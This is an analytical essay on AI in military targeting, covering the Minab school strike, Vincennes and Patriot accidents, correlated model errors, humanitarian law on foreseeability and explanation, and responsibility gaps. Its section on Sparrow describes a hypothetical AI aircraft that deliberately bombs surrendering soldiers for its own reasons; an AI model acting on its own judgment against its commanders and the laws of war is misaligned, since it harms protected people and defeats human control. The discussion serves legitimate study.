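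Early accounts mostly blamed people for the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who attributed it to human error and outdated information. According to Futurism, the New York Times reported a preliminary finding that officers had created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites the same newspaper in noting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's tools based on Claude, Anthropic's language model. GZERO Media cautioned that people were blaming AI even where there was no evidence of its use.

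Later reports described a larger role for AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, an internal Pentagon review found overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. The Pentagon has not published the review, so these remain claims by officials speaking to the press. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which is compatible with Bloomberg's account because a person could have approved Maven's recommendation.

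If Maven did recommend the site, an explanation of its output might not have saved the school. A faithful explanation could have been that an intelligence database listed the building as part of a military base, which an officer would probably have found convincing. The officer also needed to know how old the entry was and whether anything contradicted it. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers would have had to compare recent images with older ones to notice. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military's computer systems did not share information properly and the analyst's note went unread.

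Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports. Software that compares old and new satellite images could flag a new wall, and a person could check the result by looking at both images, even if nobody could explain how the software found it. To learn whether such checks work, the military would have to count the errors they miss. The Pentagon had released no findings on the Minab strike five months later, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* by Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties. By then, Airwars had recorded the names and ages of the dead from public sources.

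## Whether AI failures differ in kind from human error

People also choose wrong targets, and armed forces have long tried to limit the damage with training, supervision, second opinions and discipline. If AI failures are of the same kind, an army can compare the error rates of the crew and the machine and use whichever makes fewer mistakes. But a lower error rate may not be enough to justify using the machine if its failures differ in kind, because safeguards designed for people could miss those failures.

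"Different in kind" can mean several things. AI errors might have different causes from human errors, or occur on different inputs. Many copies of a program might make the same error at once, or do more harm before anyone can stop them. There might also be nobody who can explain the error or take the blame for it. The answer depends on which meaning is intended. It also depends on the system because, as Wood and colleagues argue, a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another.

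### The Vincennes and the Patriots

In real accidents, human and machine errors are often hard to separate. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it detected Iran Air Flight 655 leaving Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. He had it shot down about seven minutes after take-off. The US Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and expectation may have led the crew to distort what their screens showed.

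These findings fit the account by Kahn and colleagues, in which the crew went against correct data, better than the account Wood quotes, which blames overconfidence in Aegis. But the account Wood quotes also blames a poor interface, and that criticism is fair because the ship's large displays did not show altitude. Crew members had to read changing numbers off a small screen and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing.

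On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire with or without its crew's approval. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

On 2 April another Patriot unit tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes what followed in *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered the launchers to be ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired anyway, and its missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

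The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found faults in both the equipment and the way people used it. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to include the Tornado. The jet's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The aircraft might have survived if any one of these had been different.

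The conditions also made false alarms likely. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real missile, even a very low false-alarm rate could produce a fatal mistake.

The sociologist Charles Perrow had described accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small faults can interact in ways nobody anticipated, and tightly coupled, so that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Safety devices do not always help, because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, involved valves, gauges and confused operators but no AI.

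If Perrow is right, asking whether the human or the machine failed is often a mistake, because the accident came from how they were connected. His critics point to organisations such as aircraft carriers, which run complex, tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. Carriers manage this partly because anyone on deck who sees a hazard can halt a landing. A Patriot battery in automatic mode leaves little time for anyone to stop a launch.

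### Different causes

Frightened, exhausted or angry soldiers sometimes shoot people they should not. Software has none of these states, and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used this difference to argue for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until it has identified a target properly, even if the delay leads to its destruction. Arkin also thought that machines could avoid the Vincennes crew's mistake of fitting new information to an existing belief.

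Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians and fewer than half agreed that all civilians deserved dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment. Arkin claimed that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers do, though he did not expect them to behave perfectly.

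To achieve this, he proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that would break rules its designers derived from the laws of war. The governor's decisions are only as reliable as the information it receives. If a recogniser labels a lorry full of drainage pipes as a missile launcher, a rule against attacking civilian vehicles will not prevent the attack.

Emotions can also prevent killing. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and some of the survivors to protect them. Robots would not have killed out of anger, but a commander could have ordered them to kill, and robots built to follow orders would not have intervened as Thompson did.

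But many human errors have nothing to do with emotion. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had trained to recognise generic threats rather than to recognise the threats they were likely to face in Iraq or to spot false alarms. This resembles distribution shift in a neural network. People also contribute to many machine errors when they choose the training images, set the threshold or leave old data in a database.

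Poor preparation can cause both human error and AI failure, but fear, fatigue and revenge have no counterpart in software. The remedies differ where the causes do. Rest can restore a tired gunner's judgement, but a neural network will keep its blind spot unless engineers find it and retrain the network.

### Errors on different inputs

Two observers can be equally accurate and still make quite different mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a measure called error consistency to compare them. It counts how often two observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong on the same input, and then corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

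κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers are each 90% accurate. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of inputs (0.9 × 0.9) and both will be wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. κ is 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they err on exactly the same inputs.

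Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image-recognition networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The last column below converts their results to a simpler case where each observer gets 100 of 1,000 pictures wrong.

| Pair of observers | κ | Errors in common, out of 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 10 |
| A person and a standard network (ResNet-50) | 0.07 | 16 |
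| Two people | 0.33 | 40 |
| The worked example | 0.50 | 55 |
| Two networks (ResNet-50 and CORnet-S) | 0.71 | 74 |

The networks, including CORnet-S despite its being designed to imitate the primate visual system, made errors on mostly the same pictures. Their errors had little in common with people's, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks were very likely using different strategies.

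Later studies found more overlap. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested newer models on unusual images, reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) added margins of error to an earlier set of results. People still agreed with each other more than models agreed with people, but the margins were too wide to show which models were most like people.

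Part of the difference came from how the experiments presented the pictures. People saw each one for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to take in much fine detail, while the models received every pixel. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the pictures before giving them to a model. The model's agreement with people (κ) rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which halved the remaining gap between human–model and human–human agreement.

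The most recent results depend on the task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with ten people at recognising objects from black silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those agreed with people as closely as two people agreed with each other on average (κ = 0.489). Agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so some people agree less with each other than a good model does with a typical person.

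*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap. The study put 960 questions about images to people and to 20 models. The closest match between a model and the majority of people was a κ of about 0.4, while one person's κ with the majority of the others was 0.63 when everyone could read the question first and look at the image for as long as they liked. The two studies are compatible, because Athreya and Malladi also found that a model that resembled people on one task often did not on another.

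These results show that AI errors differ from human errors in degree, and that the difference has shrunk since 2020. Deceptive inputs are the clearest exception, because pixel changes too small for a person to notice can completely change a network's answer. All of these studies used everyday pictures or charts, so they do not show how closely a military recognition system's errors match a soldier's.

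Differences between human and AI errors can be an advantage. Suppose a person and a network each judge whether vehicles are military, and each is 90% accurate. If their errors overlap little more than chance would predict (κ = 0.07), the person will be right about 84 of every 100 images the network gets wrong, compared with only 45 if κ is 0.5. But the person has to judge each image before seeing the network's answer, or automation bias may remove the benefit.

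Whether a recogniser is "better than a human" may also depend on how much time the human has. In the study by Kang and colleagues, people were 67% accurate when they glimpsed an image for less than a tenth of a second and then read the question. They were 81% accurate when they read the question first and had no time limit. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat those with no time limit.

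People have trouble foreseeing errors they would not make themselves. An officer can guess that a tired sentry will miss a camouflaged tank at dusk, but has little basis for guessing that a neural network will miss a tank in plain view because it is parked on grass.

### Errors shared by many copies

Suppose an army sends 100 drones into each engagement, and each drone has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong object. The average is one wrong attack per engagement, and if the drones' errors are independent, ten or more will occur less than once in ten million engagements. Suppose instead that all 100 drones run the same software, and a flaw in it makes every drone attack the wrong object in the same 1% of engagements. The average is still one, but 99 engagements out of 100 have no wrong attacks and the other has 100.

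Real systems fall between these extremes. Copies of a program get sensor data on an object from different angles and distances, so a flaw rarely affects all copies equally. But even a small shared flaw can greatly increase the risk of a mass failure. If it accounts for a tenth of each drone's 1% error rate, all 100 drones will fail together about once in 1,000 engagements.

Human crews' errors are not independent either, because crews share doctrine and training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write software to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In 2003, Patriot crews in different units had learned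 the same habit of trusting the software.

Still, people usually vary more than copies of a program do. While the Vincennes was preparing to fire, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner from nearby, and the frigate's captain judged that the plane was not a threat. If both ships had relied on identical programs running on the same data, the second ship would have repeated the first ship's mistake.

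An army could try to restore some of this variety by buying software from several suppliers. Research on language models suggests that this helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

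Taking a majority vote among several models may not correct their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so the correct answer was outvoted on about 14%.

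Comparing models two at a time can also understate the risk that all of them will fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a few of those could have faulty answer keys. But the result suggests that every model fails on some problems for a common reason.

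In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. One possible reason is that the models learned from the same human writing. Before the release of ChatGPT, people had also tended to make errors on the same topics as the models. That comparison covered only five topics, so it is weak evidence, but if it holds, a human reviewer may share some of the errors that all the models make.

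The evidence on vision is more mixed. Geirhos and colleagues found a κ as high as 0.79 between two networks with different designs. But Kang and colleagues found that, of 518 image questions people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the 11 strongest models. Armies that combine recognisers should therefore measure how often those systems fail on the same images, instead of assuming that systems from different suppliers make different mistakes.

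Using one program everywhere also has advantages. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend the practice in hiring. They argue that flaws may be easier to find and correct when every outcome comes from one program. In weapons, a single update could correct a fault in every copy, while a change in doctrine has to reach each crew through training. They also argue that using one program need not leave more people without jobs, because the number of jobs is the same either way. That argument does not apply to weapons, because the harm is not limited by a fixed number of attacks.

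The best reason to call AI errors different in kind is that copies of the same system tend to fail in the same way. Human errors are correlated too, but training does not make 100 crews as alike as 100 copies of the same software. For the same reason, testing 100 drones that run the same software does not amount to 100 independent trials.

### Speed and scale

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre argued that the danger of a weapon depends on how much damage it could do before a person can correct it. If a person approves each attack, a software fault might cause one wrong strike before the operator notices. If the weapon attacks without approval, it can repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition or someone regains control. If many copies are in the field, they could kill large numbers of civilians or friendly troops.

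A simple formula shows how this can happen even with an accurate weapon:

wrong attacks = number of weapons × attacks per hour × error rate × hours until someone stops them

A gun crew that makes two attacks an hour and gets 5% of them wrong will make an average of half a wrong attack in five hours. One hundred drones, each attacking at the same rate but getting only 1% wrong, will make an average of ten. One hundred gun crews would make 50, but an army rarely has that many to spare, while it may well have 100 cheap drones.

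People can also make many errors very quickly. On the night of 11 July 1943, 144 transport aircraft carried American paratroopers over Allied ships and troops in Sicily. One gunner opened fire, others took this as a sign that the aircraft were hostile, and they shot down 23 before their officers could stop them. The gunners had separate weapons, but each relied on the others' judgement.

Speed and scale are therefore differences of degree, but a large enough difference can still defeat a safeguard. For example, a supervisor who can correct one attack an hour cannot keep up with one every few seconds. Designers can limit the harm without improving the recogniser, such as by giving each drone a single warhead or requiring the fleet to pause after the first few attacks.

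### Explanation and blame

After a mistaken strike, investigators can ask a soldier what happened, but with a neural network they can only examine its calculations. The soldier's account may be wrong, though. Several members of the Vincennes crew said, perhaps sincerely, that the airliner had been descending, but the ship's recordings showed that it had been climbing. Wood notes that people are opaque even to themselves, and that nobody can predict exactly what a soldier will do on a mission into unknown surroundings.

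Software errors are in one respect easier to investigate than human ones. Engineers who have the original picture and software can rerun the network and change one thing at a time, but investigators can't repeat the Vincennes crew's decision with the same beliefs and a clearer display. The network's error may still be hard to describe in words, but human error can be hard to explain too, so opacity alone does not make AI failures different in kind.

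Blame works differently for AI failures than for human error. A court can punish a soldier, and the prospect of punishment may make other soldiers more careful, but punishing a network would achieve nothing. A court can still examine what the people who decided to buy, test and launch the weapon knew and whether they took enough care, although responsibility may be hard to assign when many people each contributed a little.

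Even when a person is to blame for a mistake, no one may be held accountable. No one was court-martialed for shooting down Flight 655, and the captain of the Vincennes later received a medal for his service in command. Using software to fire a weapon removes one possible defendant, the person who would otherwise have pulled the trigger. How much this matters depends on whether the others involved can be held legally responsible.

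### Average conduct and worst cases

Arkin and Scharre come to different conclusions partly because Arkin asks whether a machine would behave better than a soldier on average, while Scharre asks how bad the worst failure could be. A weapon could behave better than soldiers on average and still fail much more severely than they would in the worst case.

Suppose human crews choose the wrong target in 2% of attacks and their errors are independent. Drones do so in only 1% of attacks, but all of their errors come from a common flaw that appears in 1% of operations and makes every attack in them wrong. Over 50 operations of 100 attacks each, the crews will make about 100 wrong attacks, spread over most of the operations. The drones will average 50, which supports Arkin. But there is a 61% chance (0.99^50) that the drones will make none, and a 39% chance that in at least one operation all 100 attacks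 will be wrong.

After 50 clean operations, an army could easily conclude, wrongly, that the drones were nearly perfect and start using more of them. The crews' steady mistakes would look worse, but they would give commanders many more chances to learn what was going wrong.

Perrow's theory also weakens Arkin's comparison, because an army rarely replaces a soldier with a robot and leaves everything else unchanged. The Patriot was not subject to fear or fatigue, but its crew still had only a minute to decide, lacked a communications link and had training that encouraged them to trust the software. The Vincennes, on the other hand, is evidence against treating a human decision as a reliable safeguard, since its crew misread correct data and 290 people died as a result.

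An army can keep some of the advantage Arkin describes while reducing the risk that concerns Scharre. If it launches ten drones instead of 100 and checks what they hit before launching more, a flaw they all share can cause at most ten wrong attacks before someone has a chance to notice. This approach is slower, and speed is often the reason for using the drones. The check also works only if someone can see what the drones hit, which is often difficult.

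## Foreseeability and explanation in the law of armed conflict

Several rules in Additional Protocol I depend on what an attacker could expect before an attack, although the Protocol does not mention software, error rates or explanations. These rules are hard to follow with a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, and Israel has not signed it. But Kwik and Van Engers (2021) note in *Algorithmic fog of war* that much of IHL is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

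### What an attacker must foresee

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Before launching a weapon, the user must therefore be able to foresee what it could hit and how far the harm could spread.

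The user of a weapon does not have to foresee the exact result of every shot. Kwik and Van Engers point out that no weapon is always accurate, and cite the view that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. But a weapon's overall performance can still be too poor for it to be lawful. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket that Croatian Serb forces fired at Zagreb in 1995, as an indiscriminate weapon because it could not be aimed at specific targets there. At its maximum range it could land about a kilometre off in any direction. Engineers understood the rocket and knew its typical error, but that error was far too large for use in a city.

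A known error rate is more useful for artillery than for a neural network that recognises targets. Shells that miss usually land near the target, so a gunner can find out who is in the danger area. The network's errors depend on what objects look like. If a drone's network mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for military ones, the mistake could happen anywhere the drone searches, and the vehicle could be a tractor in an empty field or a full bus. The user needs to know the error rate for the kinds of vehicles found where the drone will search.

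The ICRC interprets these rules in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (December 2025). It treats an autonomous attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can assess the attack's lawfulness after that. In its view, users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, taking account of changes they could reasonably foresee. They do not need to know which vehicle the weapon will hit, but activating it would be an indiscriminate attack if they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it or do not know what else could trigger it.

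Taken literally, "any and all" would rule out every weapon that sometimes misses. The same paper refers to predicting effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", a more workable standard and closer to how armies already use artillery.

Article 51 also prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm. Averaging the expected harm across possible targets can be misleading. Suppose a drone hunts military lorries in an area where 39 out of 40 have no civilians nearby and the other is beside a market with 40 people. The average is one civilian per lorry, which might not be excessive, but the harm from attacking the lorry at the market might well be. According to the ICRC, every possible strike must be proportionate. Users may count the military advantage of a wider attack only if the strikes are related, for example when loitering weapons attack radars as part of an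 assault on an air-defence system. A commander who doesn't know which lorry the drone will find could still meet this standard by keeping the market out of the search area.

Article 57 requires precautions in attack. Error rates can help a commander choose the weapon that will do the least harm to civilians, but they cannot replace verification of the target when verification is feasible. For example, a drone's low average error rate does not excuse its pilot from checking a target vehicle when the video link works.

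An army must cancel an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, but if nobody is monitoring the attack, the army will not know to cancel it. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an army from precautions it could have taken with a different weapon. If another available weapon would let a person intervene in time to reduce civilian harm, Article 57 may require the army to use that weapon instead.

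A legal reviewer under Article 36 assesses whether a weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, rather than whether a particular strike would be. Error rates are therefore central evidence, provided testers measured them in the conditions where the army intends to use the weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services for Britain's Royal Air Force, notes that reviewers need not consider unintended uses, but that a change in the intended use requires further legal advice. The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if the way it selects targets changes, including through machine learning.

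The Protocol sets no maximum error rate. Boothby expects states to treat an AI system's trustworthiness as a matter of degree, and suggests they may need to set different thresholds for different uses. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a trustworthiness score of ten out of ten, while other uses of force would require a high but imperfect score. Such thresholds would give reviewers a common standard, but only if testers can measure trustworthiness.

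### Whether the law requires an explanation

One view is that IHL regulates a weapon's effects and the decisions of the people who use it, not its inner workings. None of the three articles mentions explanation, and Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge that IHL does not explicitly prohibit weapons with opaque AI. The Orkan was unlawful in Zagreb even though its makers could explain how it worked. Few soldiers could explain the electronics in a guided missile. Boothby argues that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, as long as they respect the limits set on their use. He applies this to both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems.

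The opposing view is that people who do not know why a system selects its targets cannot show that it distinguishes between soldiers and civilians. Boothby himself notes that a system may have given the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and that the same reasoning may later produce disastrous errors. In a Lieber Institute article, Scott Sullivan points out that whether an attack was lawful often depends on whether the explanation offered for it is true. The ICRC goes furthest, considering a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, because using it would be "tantamount to blind firing".

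The comparison to firing blind is too strong for a network with frozen weights and a long record of relevant tests. Those tests let the weapon's user forecast what it will do, whereas a soldier who fires blind has no evidence about what the bullet will hit. The comparison fits better outside the conditions in which engineers tested the weapon.

The ICRC's main examples are both systems that keep learning after an attack begins and complex swarms, in which many drones can jointly behave in ways that none of them would alone. Forecasts for such systems must rely on probability distributions, and the ICRC doubts that commanders could use these to limit a weapon's effects. But gunners also rely on probability distributions, so that reliance cannot be the whole problem. The objection is much more persuasive if nobody knows the distribution, as when a swarm behaves in ways that testers have never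 seen. Elsewhere, the paper lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable, without making an exception for models that stop learning before they are deployed.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "explain" means. The ICRC illustrates the understanding it has in mind with a precision-guided bomb. The user must know whether the bomb is guided by GPS or a laser, because false satellite signals can mislead GPS guidance and smoke can block a laser. A user can know what a weapon responds to and what can disrupt it without understanding every calculation inside it. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using fully opaque AI could violate IHL, but they do not expect a commander in the field to audit an algorithm. They argue that engineers should interpret the system during development, and that the commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon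 will perform in the situation at hand.

On this reading, the law requires good grounds for expecting a weapon's effects to be lawful. Explanations are one source of such grounds, and they matter more where tests are weak. Boothby doesn't say how much opacity is acceptable, leaving that to be judged for each system and use. He also expects states fighting for survival to pursue such weapons vigorously even if a strict interpretation of the law would prohibit them. That prediction may be realistic, but it is not an argument about what the law permits.

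Tests of recognition are also limited because some objects, unlike tanks, are military only while someone uses them for military purposes. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, so even a perfect recogniser could not establish that an attack on it was lawful. The attacker would need a reason to believe the bus was still in military use, such as a current report of soldiers on board. In cases of doubt, Article 52 of the Protocol requires attackers to presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes are not in military use.

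### A strike on a civilian bus

Suppose an army sends a drone to search a road for 20 minutes for military vehicles. Nobody understands how its neural network recognises them, but the network raised no false alarms in tests on 3,000 varied civilian vehicles, and legal reviewers approved the drone. The drone then strikes a civilian bus and kills 20 passengers. Investigators suspect that the network misclassified luggage on the roof as a rocket launcher.

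The tests support a false-alarm rate below about 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1% and the drone views 200 civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Anyone who made this calculation could have foreseen a serious risk that the drone would attack some civilian vehicle, even though the commander could not have predicted an attack on this particular bus.

Whether the commander broke the law depends partly on the reviewers' instructions. If the reviewers had approved the drone only for roads without civilian traffic, the commander ignored a limit that would have protected the passengers. If they had approved it for roads like this one, the commander could rely on Boothby's argument. The launch could still be an indiscriminate attack under the ICRC's reading, by which the commander had to consider whether civilian vehicles might trigger the drone.

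Criminal guilt requires more than a breach of these rules. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a person must normally act with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as civilian deaths, the person must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowing that there is an 18% chance of a false alarm falls well short of this standard. Some legal systems require only that the person recognised a risk and accepted it. A commander who knew the 18% figure might meet that lower standard, but one who had heard only that the drone had passed its tests probably would not.

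Kwik and Van Engers warn that the opacity of AI could protect users and designers from prosecution by keeping them ignorant. The problem is less severe outside criminal law, because an army can discipline a careless commander or change its instructions without proving a war crime.

Intent is even harder to prove against the developer. Kwik and Van Engers discuss *United States v. Coscia*, in which a trader's software placed false orders to manipulate markets. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for programs that would place such orders. If he had asked only for profit, and the software had learned to place false orders without being told to, a conviction would have been much less likely. Nobody asked the drone's developers to make it attack buses. They could still be at fault if they hid a failed test or never tested the network on loaded buses, but a court would more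 likely treat this as negligence than as a war crime.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame for what some autonomous weapons do. He starts from the principle that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he writes, an army treats its enemies like vermin. He imagines an aircraft whose sophisticated AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI has reasons for the attack, such as avoiding having to guard prisoners.

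Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned about the system's limits, and they cannot control the choices of a system that learns from experience. The commander ordered the mission but did not control the choice of target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to bear responsibility. An army could hold the commander responsible anyway, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair.

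The drone that hit the bus is much simpler than Sparrow's aircraft because it has no aims of its own and cannot revise its instructions. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, and that the officer who orders its use remains responsible for the risk. His argument therefore applies to weapons that are far more autonomous than this drone.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) reply that child soldiers illustrate the opposite of what Sparrow claims. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for the killings they committed. Giving a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it is negligent, as when an adult hands a learner the car keys and stays at home. Simpson and Müller argue that the officers and politicians who deploy nearly autonomous weapons are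 likewise responsible for the unjust killings that result.

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, objects that Sparrow's description of the machine is incoherent, because a weapon can't make genuine decisions yet bear no responsibility for them. If it doesn't really decide, the decisions belong to the people who built and used it. This is a good answer for the drone, which "chose" the bus because the bus scored above a threshold that someone had set. It is less conclusive against the comparison with children, who seem to make real decisions before they are fully responsible for them.

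Simpson and Müller nevertheless find a different gap, in which everyone has done their duty and nobody deserves blame. They compare weapons to bridges. A regulator sets the required reliability, engineers build to that standard, and users respect the weight limit. If rainfall expected once in 300 years then destroys the bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault. In the bus example, the reviewers, developers and commander correspond to the regulator, engineers and users. If the standard was adequate and each of them met it, the passengers' deaths could fall into this gap.

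Simpson and Müller accept such deaths only if the weapon exposes enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if its makers reduce that risk as far as technology allows. Because the first condition concerns total risk, an army that carries out many more attacks could fail it even with a lower error rate.

### State responsibility

Compensation can be due even when nobody deserves blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of a drug that makes 1 in 1,000 patients hallucinate. The company may be right to sell it and still owe those patients compensation.

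A state can also owe compensation even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The passengers' families would not have to identify a criminal. If the reviewers had approved the drone after inadequate tests and the commander had launched it in good faith, the state could be responsible even though none of them had committed a war crime.

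The state must still have committed a violation, however. According to Kwik and Van Engers, IHL does not penalise attackers who acted rationally and in good faith but made a reasonable mistake. A state that had tested the drone thoroughly and taken every feasible precaution could argue that it had committed no violation, which would leave the families dependent on voluntary payments. The ICRC's position would make this defence much harder, because a good test record might not be enough if using a weapon is unlawful whenever its user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. Whether the state owes the families anything could therefore depend on how the dispute over explanation is settled. Even if it does owe them something, victims rarely have access to a court that will hear claims against a foreign state.

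### What records add to an investigation

To establish who was responsible, investigators need to know what people did and what they could have known. Traceability can provide this even if the network remains opaque. The launch order would show whether the commander kept to the approved area, and test reports would show whether the developers had tested the system on loaded buses. If a log showed that someone had lowered the score needed for an attack from 0.9 to 0.7, investigators could ask who did it and why. If an update had changed the network's weights after the legal review, the state might have failed to review the weapon again.

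Records can also reveal interference. Kwik and Van Engers point out that an enemy trying to hide from a weapon may, without intending or foreseeing it, cause the weapon to misclassify a civilian. But a commander who knew about the tactic and launched the weapon anyway would have less of an excuse.

The most useful evidence would be the drone's last pictures and their scores, if the army received them before impact. Engineers could then test whether removing the luggage from the pictures lowered the score. Boothby is concerned that investigators, who can understand and learn from human errors, may be unable to identify what went wrong in an AI system, at least in time to prevent a repeat. The test would partly address this concern. Kwik and Van Engers add that the army would need to correct every other weapon that uses the same algorithm.

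Reliability is a rate, so one strike cannot show whether the drone met its requirement. The army would need records from many missions, including those in which nothing went wrong. These records would also affect what later commanders could claim not to have known. If two investigations had already traced strikes to luggage on bus roofs, a commander who sent the same drone along a bus route could hardly call a third such strike unforeseeable.

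## Unpredictable weapons and the risk of escalation

An investigation into a mistaken strike can take months, but if the strike killed another state's soldiers, that state's leaders may have only hours to decide whether it was deliberate and how to respond. Unpredictable systems could also cause a crisis if opposing automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, or if leaders act on a machine's advice without being able to check it. Governments have some experience of all three problems, but little of it involves AI.

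### A strike that looks deliberate

Suppose a drone from state A patrols a disputed border and attacks anything its neural network classifies as a missile launcher. It mistakes a field kitchen in state B for a launcher and kills 12 soldiers. B's leaders can tell whose drone it was, but not why it attacked. If they think A is testing their resolve, they may shell the base that launched the drone. A's leaders, who ordered no attack on B, then see the shelling as unprovoked and come under pressure to retaliate.

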